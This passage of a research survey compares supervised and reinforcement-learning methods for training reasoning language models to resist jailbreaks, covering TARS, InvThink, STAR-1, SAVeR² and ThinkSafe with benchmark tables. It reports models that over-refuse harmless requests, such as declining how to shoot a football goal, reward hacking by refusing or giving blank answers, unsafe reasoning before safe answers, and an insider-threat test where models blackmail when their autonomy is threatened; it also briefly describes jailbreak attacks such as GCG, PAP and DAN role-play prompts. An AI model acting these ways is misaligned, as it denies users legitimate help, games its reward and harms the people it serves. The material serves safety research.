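The methods also differed in what they could learn about safety. For a harmful prompt, the reward came from OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores a text for harassment, violence and other kinds of harm. If $m$ is the highest of these scores for the model's answer, the reward is

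$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer with a highest score of 0.08 earned the full reward, and one with 0.6 earned 0.4. For harmless prompts, a general preference model scored how well the answer completed the task. A response without properly marked reasoning earned nothing in either case. GRPO and DPO used these rewards, but the main SFT model did not. The paper describes no safety filter for its traces, so wherever R1 gave a harmful answer, SFT probably taught the model to give one too.

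### The safety-refusal frontier

Two safety-trained models are hard to compare if one is more cautious than the other. Suppose one gives harmful responses to 10% of jailbreaks and refuses 20% of harmless requests, while the other has rates of 15% and 10%. Neither is clearly better, and a different mixture of training prompts might have reversed their positions. The researchers therefore trained each method five times, with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the 2,000 training prompts. They plotted each method's five models by resistance to jailbreaks and compliance with harmless requests. The line through the five points is the method's safety-refusal frontier. A method has a better frontier than another if it is safer at the same level of over-refusal.

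For the safety axis, the researchers averaged HarmBench results under four attacks, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and PAP. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens to append to the request, and PAP rephrases the request using persuasion techniques. The researchers optimized every attack except PAP against each trained model, which is a harder test than the ready-made templates that Mou and colleagues used. HarmBench's own classifier judged the answers. It was not used to compute the rewards, so GRPO could not have trained the model to exploit its errors. The researchers measured over-refusal on the safe prompts in XSTest.

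GRPO with reasoning had the best frontier. Raising the share of harmful prompts made its models safer but also more likely to refuse, and it shortened their reasoning. RL without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning on average across the four attacks, but not under GCG alone. The SFT and DPO models hardly became safer as the share of harmful prompts rose.

The paper plots the frontiers without listing their values, but it gives more detailed figures for the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Those figures imply attack success rates of about 10% under GCG and 6% under PAIR for GRPO, compared with about 18% and at least 25% for SFT. The GRPO model also did better than the SFT and DPO models on tests of general ability.

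A plausible reason SFT responds weakly to the mixture is that a larger share of harmful prompts gives the model more examples of R1 handling such requests but doesn't change how R1 handles them. In GRPO, the mixture changes the balance between the safety reward and the task reward, which can make the model more or less cautious on requests it can't confidently classify.

The finding about RL without reasoning is harder to interpret. SFT on traces did not beat RL without reasoning, as it should have if reasoning were the main source of safety, but the two models also differed in training algorithm and source of responses. Comparing GRPO with and without reasoning isolates the effect of traces better, and there the traces helped. The experiment therefore supports combining traces with rewards much more strongly than it supports ranking one above the other.

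SFT might have done badly because R1's traces were poor or because the model needed more training, so the researchers tested both explanations. In one rerun they sampled sixteen traces per prompt and kept the eight with the highest rewards. In another they reused the harmful prompts from the warm-up and doubled the number of passes to six. Neither version became very safe, which makes it less likely that a simple change to the data or a longer run would have closed the gap. But the filter was weak, because if more than eight of R1's sixteen answers to a prompt were unsafe, some unsafe answers would have stayed in the training set. They also found that SFT's results depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of traces or the compute, yet the reruns used only $10^{-4}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$, both well above the warm-up's rate.

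In another analysis, the researchers looked for GRPO's advantage in the models' internal representations. They reduced each model's representations of GCG attack prompts and safe XSTest prompts to two dimensions and measured the margin between the two groups. Carnegie Mellon University reports margins of 2.21 for GRPO with reasoning, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for RL without reasoning. The researchers suggest that the wide margin helps GRPO models tell harmful requests from harmless ones before they start to reason. The other three values fit this explanation poorly, since RL without reasoning has the narrowest margin but a better frontier than SFT.

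The GRPO models adjusted the length of their reasoning to the request. On Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful and questionable requests, the evenly mixed model averaged 290 tokens of reasoning for hate speech and 457 for requests for specialist advice, where the right answer is less obvious. The frontier was also better than those of two larger models from elsewhere: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, by a small margin, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activations when it begins to produce harmful text.

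### Warm-up and prompt mixture

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* runs GRPO after three versions of a supervised warm-up, and a light one worked best. This standard version used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for three passes. The heavy version used $10^{-4}$ for six passes and began to overfit, with its loss on held-out examples rising. After the heavy version, GRPO produced a narrower frontier and more refusals. A very light warm-up, at $10^{-5}$, gave the worst frontier of the three.

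The researchers attribute the standard warm-up's advantage to more varied responses, which give GRPO a wider range to select from. To measure this variety, they sampled eight responses to each harmless training prompt and scored them with the reward model.

| Warm-up learning rate | Average score | Best score of eight |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.893 | 0.947 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ (standard) | 0.912 | 0.950 |
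| $10^{-4}$ (heavy) | 0.849 | 0.912 |

These scores only weakly support that explanation. If variety were the main advantage, the standard warm-up should show a large gap between its best and average responses, but its gap is the smallest of the three, and its responses were better on average. The heavy warm-up also had the lowest best score, yet it led to a better frontier than the lightest one. The ablation does show that more SFT before GRPO can leave the final model worse off. A developer who has already trained a supervised-only model to convergence may therefore gain less from adding GRPO than TARS did.

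The mixture of prompts mattered even more. In early runs, the researchers used only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward soon reached its maximum, and the responses became much shorter. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. A model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail can earn the full safety reward with a refusal, a blank answer or a remark about sweet cocktails, none of which requires reasoning about the request.

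The resulting model also refused harmless requests. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that instructions might encourage someone to injure another player, and declined. When the warm-up data still contained some empty traces, the model stopped reasoning altogether and refused immediately, so the researchers removed such traces from the final recipe.

Adding harmless prompts with a task reward prevented the collapse, and the OR-Bench prompts reduced over-refusal further without making the models less safe. Using only harmful prompts and scoring the answers with the general preference model gave a similar frontier but a smaller range of trade-offs. A safety-only reward on harmful prompts is therefore a poor test of what GRPO can do, because the model can easily earn the reward without learning to distinguish between requests.

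### Twelve combinations of teacher and student

TARS tested one small student, with traces from one teacher. In their reconstruction of deliberative alignment, Pathmanathan and Huang published attack success rates for three teachers and four students, both after SFT and after a further GRPO stage. They used one pass of GRPO, with no penalty for drifting from the SFT model. DAN, one of their three tests, is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online, many of which tell the model to play a character without restrictions.

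The table shows the attack success rate for a single response, in percent, first after SFT and then after GRPO.

| Student | Teacher | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | R1-Qwen-1.5B | 15.7 → 20.7 | 14.4 → 20.6 | 13.4 → 13.7 |
| | R1-Llama-8B | 13.3 → 15.3 | 11.6 → 14.0 | 13.4 → 9.2 |
| | R1-Qwen-32B | 18.5 → 22.4 | 15.4 → 24.0 | 12.1 → 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | R1-Qwen-1.5B | 24.5 → 15.6 | 26.4 → 19.3 | 15.9 → 13.4 |
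| | R1-Llama-8B | 27.9 → 14.8 | 26.5 → 10.2 | 12.7 → 8.6 |
| | R1-Qwen-32B | 30.1 → 21.6 | 24.0 → 25.2 | 12.1 → 12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | R1-Qwen-1.5B | 25.3 → 25.4 | 20.0 → 22.4 | 12.7 → 11.8 |
| | R1-Llama-8B | 18.5 → 34.9 | 11.0 → 34.1 | 8.9 → 28.1 |
| | R1-Qwen-32B | 25.1 → 24.4 | 25.6 → 24.8 | 28.1 → 14.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | R1-Qwen-1.5B | 18.0 → 17.0 | 18.2 → 18.7 | 16.6 → 11.8 |
| | R1-Llama-8B | 39.8 → 40.2 | 41.0 → 40.9 | 30.5 → 31.9 |
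| | R1-Qwen-32B | 33.5 → 34.0 | 27.2 → 23.8 | 15.6 → 11.8 |

On average, GRPO made almost no difference. Attack success across the twelve combinations went from 24.2% to 23.9% on DAN, from 21.8% to 23.2% on WildJailbreak and from 16.0% to 15.1% on StrongREJECT. Of the 36 individual results, 17 improved, 18 got worse and one stayed the same.

DAN has 1,405 prompts and WildJailbreak has 2,000, so a difference of more than about three points on either is unlikely to be chance. Some of these changes are much larger. With R1-Llama-8B as teacher, GRPO cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 26.5% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B but raised it from 11.0% to 34.1% for Llama-3.2-1B, which had been one of the safest students after SFT.

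After SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the student that gained most, scored between 13% and 26% on a subset of MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%. GRPO raised its accuracy to between 41% and 44%. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from GRPO repairing a model that SFT had left producing confused or badly formed answers. TARS started from the same Qwen model but used a different warm-up.

The flat average is more striking because the Llama Guard model that rewarded the rollouts also measured attack success, which should have favored GRPO.

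The training prompts may explain the difference from TARS. Pathmanathan and Huang took theirs from STAR-41K, a collection of labelled harmful requests. After SFT, a student probably refuses many of these in every rollout, so GRPO can learn nothing from those prompts. In TARS, up to two fifths of the harmful prompts came from a search for requests that the warmed-up model got wrong, so more prompts would have produced both safe and unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang did not test this explanation, and it would not explain why some students became much less safe.

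Choosing among several sampled responses did better than GRPO on average, without further training. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each prompt and picked the one whose internal representation least resembled that of the original chat model, on the theory that unsafe answers are left over from before safety training. Applied after GRPO, this cut attack success by an average of 22% on DAN, 35% on WildJailbreak and 48% on StrongREJECT, relative to a single response. Picking one of the eight at random did not help consistently. The method takes about eight times as much compute per answer and lowered MMLU accuracy by around a tenth. Its success suggests that after GRPO, the models still answered many prompts safely only some of the time.

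### InvThink

*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found more consistent gains from adding GRPO, on larger models. In each safety reasoning trace, the model lists ways a response could cause harm, works out the consequences of each, and sets constraints that the answer must satisfy. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traces for SFT. The GRPO stage used a fifth of the training prompts, with four rollouts per prompt. Its reward was based on the Moderation API, as in TARS, but there was no separate reward for completing harmless tasks.

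The researchers ran both stages on three models, and also trained versions on the original prompts and answers without traces. They used three tests. TRIDENT contains harmful requests in law, medicine and finance, and a panel of three language models scores the responses from 1 to 5, where lower is safer. SafetyBench has multiple-choice questions about safety. The insider-threat test measures how often a model acting as a company's agent takes harmful action, such as blackmail, when someone threatens its autonomy or its goals conflict with the company's. The table gives each result after SFT and after GRPO.

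| Model and SFT data | TRIDENT harmfulness | SafetyBench accuracy | Insider-threat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-7B** | | | |
| Answers only | 2.49 → 2.17 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| Traces and answers | 2.22 → 1.97 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Answers only | 2.11 → 1.87 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| Traces and answers | 1.71 → 1.53 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
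| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| Answers only | 1.95 → 1.62 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.04 → 0.02 |
| Traces and answers | 1.58 → 1.22 | 0.87 → 0.89 | 0.01 → 0.00 |

GRPO improved every result, but for the models trained on traces, most of the improvement came from SFT. Before any safety training, the three models scored between 3.12 and 3.38 on TRIDENT. SFT on traces accounted for 79% of the total reduction in that score on Gemma-7B, 90% on Qwen2.5-7B and 81% on Qwen3-8B. GRPO added one to three percentage points on SafetyBench. On the insider-threat test, the models took only one or two harmful actions per hundred trials after SFT with traces, so there was almost no room for GRPO to improve the result.

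The traces did not make GRPO more effective either. GRPO lowered the TRIDENT score by 0.24 to 0.33 points without traces and by 0.18 to 0.36 with them. SFT on traces alone roughly matched answer-only SFT followed by GRPO on Gemma-7B and Qwen3-8B, and beat it on Qwen2.5-7B. TARS, by contrast, found that RL on bare answers beat SFT on traces. The quality of the traces may be one reason, since Kim and colleagues used Gemini traces written to produce safe answers, whereas TARS used free-form R1 traces with no safety filter. TARS also tested its models with optimized jailbreaks, while TRIDENT mostly measures responses to requests that violate professional ethics.

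A separate comparison on Qwen3-8B included GRPO without SFT. The TRIDENT score was 3.12 for the original model, 1.58 after SFT alone, 1.43 after GRPO alone and 1.22 after both. Either stage alone produced most of the improvement. GRPO alone did slightly better than SFT alone, unlike in *Think-Reflect-Revise*, where SFT alone was clearly ahead. Qwen3-8B could already reason, which probably made useful traces easier to find with GRPO without a supervised warm-up.

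These gains come from extra training as well as a different method. SFT took 27 GPU-hours and GRPO another 45, so the final model used more than two and a half times the SFT model's training compute. Kim and colleagues did not train an SFT model for the additional 45 hours. Pathmanathan and Huang also added GRPO after SFT without such a control, but their average barely changed, so extra compute is less of a concern.

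Over-refusal makes InvThink's low harmfulness scores less impressive. In a test of two trace formats, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by SFT on data in which every answer was a refusal, and both versions refused 98% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Qwen3-8B refused 36% after SFT and GRPO. They suggest that GRPO may restore some helpfulness, but the two figures come from different models, so the comparison doesn't measure GRPO's effect. When they added a penalty for refusing prompts that the safety judge considered harmless, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell only to 32%, and the model still gave no harmful responses in 300 attempts on StrongREJECT.

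## Reinforcement learning on the prompts of a supervised dataset

A developer who already has good safety reasoning traces can train a model to imitate them, or keep only the prompts and let the model find its own responses through RL. *Beyond SFT*, the December 2025 paper that also tested CPO, tried both on the STAR-1 dataset.

### The STAR-1 dataset

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, began with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category. Given each request and its policy, DeepSeek-R1 produced a reasoning trace and an answer. GPT-4o then scored the results from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. The researchers took the 2,368 examples that scored 10 on all three and cut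 them to 1,000, keeping categories and sources balanced.

SFT on so few examples takes about 45 minutes on eight GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, it raised the average share of safe responses across four benchmarks from 45.4% to 93.3%. The strict filter contributed to this gain, since the model reached only 83.9% with 1,000 lower-scoring examples from the same pipeline. It reached 67.1% with 1,000 examples from SafeChain, an earlier dataset of safety traces. The supervised model in *Beyond SFT* is therefore a stronger baseline for RL than the one in TARS, which was trained on R1 traces with no safety filter.

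### REINFORCE++ and the reward model

*Beyond SFT* trained its RL model on the STAR-1 prompts without the traces. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a general preference model, provided the rewards by scoring each response's trace and answer together. The training algorithm was REINFORCE++. Its main difference from GRPO is that it compares each response with the whole training batch, often a thousand responses or more, rather than with the other responses to the same prompt.

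Let $r$ be the reward for a response of $T$ tokens. REINFORCE++ first computes a value $A_t$ for each token and then normalizes it:

$$A_t = r - \beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})}, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \frac{A_t - m}{s + \delta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $A_t$ over the batch. The sum penalizes drift from the reference model between token $t$ and the end of the response, so its tokens can have different advantages. The clipping works as in GRPO.

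Suppose four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the last response an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. It would assign the same advantages if one response were safe and three were equally harmful. If the batch has a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, REINFORCE++ gives all four responses an advantage of about +1, ignoring the drift penalty. With REINFORCE++, however, a prompt's difficulty affects the advantage, so even the best available response to a hard prompt can get a negative one.

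REINFORCE++ can also learn from a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward, whereas GRPO gets no learning signal from such a prompt. Chen and colleagues call this loss of signal "advantage collapse" and point out that it can happen while a model is still unsafe. Advantage collapse may be common on STAR prompts. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) sampled five responses to each of 3,000 harmful prompts from the larger STAR collection. For Qwen3-8B, the safety scores of both the traces and the answers varied across the five responses on only 877 prompts.

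Comparing responses across the batch may also reduce overfitting. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 30 competition mathematics questions. GRPO reached 95% on those questions and 0% on the following year's, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. STAR-1 is also a small dataset, so training on its prompts with GRPO might work less well than it did with REINFORCE++.

### Safety after SFT and RL

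The table shows safety scores on AttaQ and AIR-Bench, where higher is safer. GPT-4o judged the AIR-Bench responses.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | | |
| Before safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | |
| Before safety training | 0.73 | 0.40 |
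| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL did better than SFT on STAR-1 in all four comparisons. On the DeepSeek model, SFT achieved 95% of RL's improvement on AttaQ and over 80% on AIR-Bench. On Qwen3-8B, it achieved a little over 60% on each benchmark. RL led in nearly all of AIR-Bench's risk categories, and SFT made Qwen3-8B slightly worse on defamation.

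The lead of 0.02 to 0.03 on AttaQ is weak evidence for RL. The models that scored AttaQ and supplied the rewards are both general preference models, so they may share some biases that have little to do with safety. The lead of 0.07 on AIR-Bench is more substantial, but like CPO's gain there, it could partly reflect greater caution. The supervised model may also have had too little training. *Beyond SFT* used half the learning rate and twice the batch size that Wang and colleagues report, which meant about 20 updates instead of 40.

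The choice of supervised dataset mattered far more than the choice between SFT and RL. On the DeepSeek model, replacing SafeChain with STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39, while replacing SFT with RL raised it by another 0.02. On Qwen3-8B, training on SafeChain lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.49. *Beyond SFT* attributes SafeChain's poor results to noisier, less strictly filtered data.

SafeChain looks better in Wang and colleagues' tests than in *Beyond SFT*. Training on all 40,000 of its examples raised the same DeepSeek model's average from 45.4% to 70.6%, as judged by Llama Guard. *Beyond SFT* used different benchmarks and made only one pass over SafeChain, because longer training damaged the model's reasoning ability. Both papers still place SafeChain far behind STAR-1. RL avoids the risk of choosing poor traces, but it depends on a good reward model.

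### Traces and model families

*Beyond SFT* also trained IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, a hybrid of the transformer and Mamba architectures. SFT on STAR-1 raised its AttaQ score by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that STAR-1 suits models derived from DeepSeek because R1 generated the traces. As evidence, it compares the models' average negative log-probability on the 60% of STAR-1 tokens to which each assigned the lowest probability. The average was lower for the DeepSeek model, so the traces were more predictable to that model.

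However, SFT changes a model mostly at tokens to which it assigns low probability, so the model should learn less from predictable traces. That R1 generated the traces isn't enough to explain the gain either, since SFT on R2D-R1, whose traces also came from an R1 model, helped the same model much less.

A simpler explanation is that the DeepSeek model had more room to improve. Granite and Qwen3-8B both started with higher scores, and Qwen3-8B gained only 0.05 from SFT. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six Qwen3 models on STAR-1. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, went from 41% safe answers to 81%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 80% to 93%. The four larger models all started above 95% and hardly changed. So a model from another family can gain as much as the DeepSeek model did when it starts from a low score.

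Room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because Granite remained below the DeepSeek model after SFT. The traces may also suit some kinds of model better than others. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three ordinary chat models on STAR-1, and their safety rose by an average of 10.7 points with the traces and 14.3 points with the answers alone. For models distilled from R1, removing the traces lowered safety by 18.5 points. Whether a model already reasons before answering may therefore matter more than whether it derives from a DeepSeek model, but the test can't separate the two because all its reasoning models came from R1. RL improved Granite's average by more than 0.05, a modest gain that required no traces from another model.

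### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

A model can work out how to fulfil a harmful request in its trace and then refuse it in its answer. The refusal gives little protection if users or other software can read the trace. Yun and colleagues found an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer in 25.2% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to StrongREJECT before safety training. Both the trace and the answer were unsafe in another 52.1% of responses, and a safe trace led to an unsafe answer in only 1.3%. More than half of the safe answers therefore followed unsafe reasoning.

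The reward in *Beyond SFT* covers the reasoning trace as well as the answer, so RL could have made both safer. But the paper scores them separately only for the original DeepSeek model, whose full responses were less safe than its answers alone. The paper therefore doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from safer reasoning.

Traces are also harder to judge than answers. When Yun and colleagues compared six automated judges with human annotators on responses to 100 prompts, every judge was less accurate on traces. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 87% on answers and 63% on traces, Llama Guard's was 86% and 80%, and GPT-4o's was 90% and 85%. A reward that covers the trace may therefore contain more errors than one that covers only the answer.

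### SAVeR² and the BSA benchmark

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and several RL methods on both answers and reasoning. It used Beyond Safe Answers (BSA), a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues designed to find models that give safe answers without understanding the risk. The benchmark's 2,000 prompts are of three kinds. Some mix harmful and harmless requests, and the model should not treat the harmless part as dangerous. Others contain several risks, of which a model might notice only the most obvious, and the rest contain one subtle risk. Zheng and colleagues kept only prompts that at least three of five leading reasoning models had answered safely without understanding the risk.

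BSA's two main scores are Safe@1, the average share of sampled answers that are safe, and Think@1, the share of traces that identify all the risks correctly. A trace can fail on Think@1 without containing anything harmful, for instance by missing one of several risks. Think@1 therefore measures how well a model understands the risks, which is related to how safe its reasoning is but not the same.

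The table shows both scores in percent for three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. RealSafe-R1 is another supervised dataset of safety traces. PPO is an older RL method that trains a separate value model. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Training | 1.5B Safe@1 | 1.5B Think@1 | 7B Safe@1 | 7B Think@1 | 14B Safe@1 | 14B Think@1 |
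|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 11.0 | 71.8 | 24.6 | 85.1 | 38.4 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 91.6 | 29.3 | 93.5 | 45.4 | 97.3 | 57.0 |
| SFT on RealSafe-R1 | 95.1 | 31.1 | 98.3 | 54.9 | 99.6 | 63.4 |
| DPO | 97.9 | 30.1 | 96.1 | 29.4 | 96.3 | 33.9 |
| PPO | 94.8 | 23.4 | 97.4 | 46.0 | 98.3 | 12.3 |
| RLOO | 94.6 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 28.6 | 99.9 | 31.4 |
| GRPO | 93.0 | 26.6 | 98.8 | 27.3 | 99.9 | 40.9 |
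| SAVeR² | 95.8 | 30.6 | 98.9 | 77.9 | 99.8 | 76.3 |

GRPO gave slightly safer answers than SFT on STAR-1 at every model size, but its reasoning scores were lower. On the 7B model, it raised Safe@1 by 27 points but Think@1 by less than three. On the 14B model, DPO, PPO and RLOO lowered the reasoning score, although over 96% of their answers were safe. GRPO's advantage in answer safety also depended on the test. The 7B model resisted 99.2% of WildJailbreak prompts after GRPO and 89.6% after SFT, but on plain StrongREJECT requests SFT scored higher, at 99.0% to GRPO's 92.0%.

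The rewards probably explain much of this pattern. The DPO, PPO, RLOO and GRPO models were trained on a single signal for whether the response was safe, and a model can refuse without identifying every risk. The STAR-1 traces had all passed a check for sound reasoning, so SFT trained the model directly on such reasoning, while the standard RL models learned it only if it helped them earn the reward.

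SAVeR² itself uses GRPO, so its much higher scores on the two larger models show that RL can improve reasoning when the reward depends on it. GPT-4o gives separate rewards for assessing the risk in the trace, avoiding harmful content, keeping the trace and answer consistent, and offering useful advice. Sun and colleagues removed three of these rewards in turn on the 7B model. The last column combines BSA's two scores, with more weight on Think@1.

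| Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | BSA combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 99.6 | 98.4 | 78.0 |
| Without risk assessment | 93.7 | 89.6 | 52.1 |
| Without harmful-content reward | 78.2 | 66.4 | 46.1 |
| Without consistency | 92.8 | 93.2 | 47.9 |

Removing the risk-assessment reward lowered the BSA score by 26 points but the StrongREJECT score by only six. This reward measures whether the trace covers all the key risks, which is almost exactly what Think@1 measures. GPT-4o is also the judge Zheng and colleagues chose for BSA. SAVeR² was therefore trained much more directly for this test than the other methods were, and part of its lead may not extend to other ways of judging reasoning. Yun and colleagues found that online RL isn't essential for improving traces. Their version of DPO, which scores the trace and answer separately, reduced unsafe content in the traces and answers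 of three reasoning models.

SAVeR² begins with a short supervised warm-up on traces for 100 STAR-1 prompts. Sun and colleagues report results for a version labeled SFT, which is apparently the warm-up alone. On the 7B model, SFT raised Think@1 from 24.6% to 30.5%, and RL then raised it to 77.9%. On the 1.5B model, SFT accounted for most of the gain, raising the score from 11.0% to 26.0%, while RL added less than five points. The large gain from SFT on the smaller model is surprising because a single pass over 100 examples at the stated batch size amounts to one update.

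In a separate test, Sun and colleagues ran the RL stage on the 1.5B model with and without the warm-up. After 20 steps the training reward was 0.75 with the warm-up and 0.42 without it, and after 100 steps it was 0.89 with it and 0.72 without. The warm-up helped most early on, but training rewards don't show how safe either model would be on new prompts. Training also converged on RL prompts of moderate difficulty but not on randomly chosen ones.

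BSA scores are hard to compare between papers. Zheng and colleagues measured a Think@1 of 8.7% for the original 7B model, while Sun and colleagues report 24.6%. This makes SAVeR²'s largest result, a rise from 38.0% to 73.0% for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, harder to interpret. The starting figures are identical to Zheng and colleagues', so some of the gain may come from a difference in measurement.

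The high reasoning scores also came with over-refusal. The 7B model's safety results match those of a version trained without harmless prompts. That version refused 42% of the safe requests in XSTest, compared with 30% for SFT on STAR-1 and 61% for RealSafe-R1. Adding harmless prompts and rewards for answering them cut SAVeR²'s refusal rate to 10%, but its resistance to WildJailbreak fell from 98.4% to 95.6%.

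## Supervised training on a model's own answers compared with GRPO

In most of the experiments so far, the SFT model imitated another model's traces while the RL model learned from its own responses. Running SFT on a model's own safe responses would remove that difference, but a model that complies with most harmful requests writes few refusals to learn from. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) solves this by telling the model which prompts are harmful.

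### Refusal steering

ThinkSafe generates training data with a frozen copy of the model it will train. For each harmful prompt, the copy writes a reasoning trace and a refusal after receiving this instruction: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." It answers harmless prompts without an added instruction. Llama Guard 3 screens all the responses. ThinkSafe then uses SFT to train the model on the prompts and the responses that passed, leaving out the instruction, so the model learns to refuse on its own as it already could when instructed.

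Deliberative alignment also deletes part of the prompt before SFT, but that part is a set of written rules. ThinkSafe's instruction contains no rules, so the model must already be able to recognize and explain the harm. For the encoded payment request, it would have to work out what is wrong with hiding payments from the police. Lee and colleagues expect models to have this ability if they had safety training before their reasoning training, and warn that ThinkSafe may fail on base models.

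The models tested rarely ignored the instruction. Llama Guard 3 rejected 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful prompts, and under 0.5% for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The training data were also much closer to the model's normal writing than a teacher's traces were. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average negative log-probability per token was about 0.44 on its own data and 1.99 on STAR-1.

Lee and colleagues also calculate how far a safe model has to depart from the original. Let $p$ be the probability that the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ answers a prompt safely. Let $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ be the same model restricted to its safe responses, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. For any model $\pi$ that gives only safe responses, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original is

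$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log p + \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{safe}})$$

The first term is unavoidable. The second is zero only if the new model gives the original model's safe responses in their original proportions. A developer could aim for this by sampling without an instruction and discarding the unsafe responses, but with $p$ at 0.01, finding one safe response takes 100 samples on average. Steering with an instruction produces a safe response almost every time, but it usually makes the second term greater than zero, because refusals written under an instruction differ somewhat from those the model would write without one.

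As a control, Lee and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt without the instruction and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. SFT on these data did not make Qwen3-8B safer. Its average error on their safety tests was 19.6% before training and 21.3% after, compared with 4.5% with ThinkSafe. However, the filter is so strict that it removes nearly all the prompts from which the model could learn. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing. Keeping one safe response whenever any of the five was safe would better test whether steering is necessary.

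The safety gains depended on the reasoning in the refusals. When Lee and colleagues removed the traces from the refusals but kept them in the harmless examples, the average error of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, about where it had been before any safety training. Simply telling the model to refuse produced better training data than asking it to assess the prompt's risks or examine the user's intent.

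### ThinkSafe and GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 model, using the same prompts, optimizer and batch size. GRPO sampled eight rollouts per prompt. Its reward combined Llama Guard 3's probability that the response was safe with a check that the response contained properly marked reasoning.

The safety error is the mean of four percentages: the rates of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the rate of over-refusal on XSTest. It was 48.2% initially, 37.0% with GRPO and 29.65% with ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe took 3.05 hours, including data generation, and GRPO took 21.3 hours, about seven times as long.

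A variant of ThinkSafe did better still, with a safety error of 26.4%. For harmless prompts, it replaces the usual SFT loss with a counterpart to GRPO's KL penalty:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid q, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid q, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid q, y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the original model would begin an answer with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Here" 40% of the time. If the sampled answer begins with "Sure", ordinary SFT makes "Sure" more likely, while the KL version trains the model to keep the 60/40 split. It therefore disturbs the model's behavior on harmless prompts less.

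The safety error is a crude summary because over-refusal makes up only a quarter of it. A model that refused every prompt would score 25%, better than any of these models. ThinkSafe's lead does not come from blanket refusal, though, because it refused only 6.4% of the XSTest prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered ThinkSafe's data, rewarded GRPO's rollouts and judged the harmful-response tests, so both methods could have benefited from harmful responses it misses. When Lee and colleagues filtered ThinkSafe's data with a different classifier, WildGuard, the safety error hardly changed, at 29.8%.

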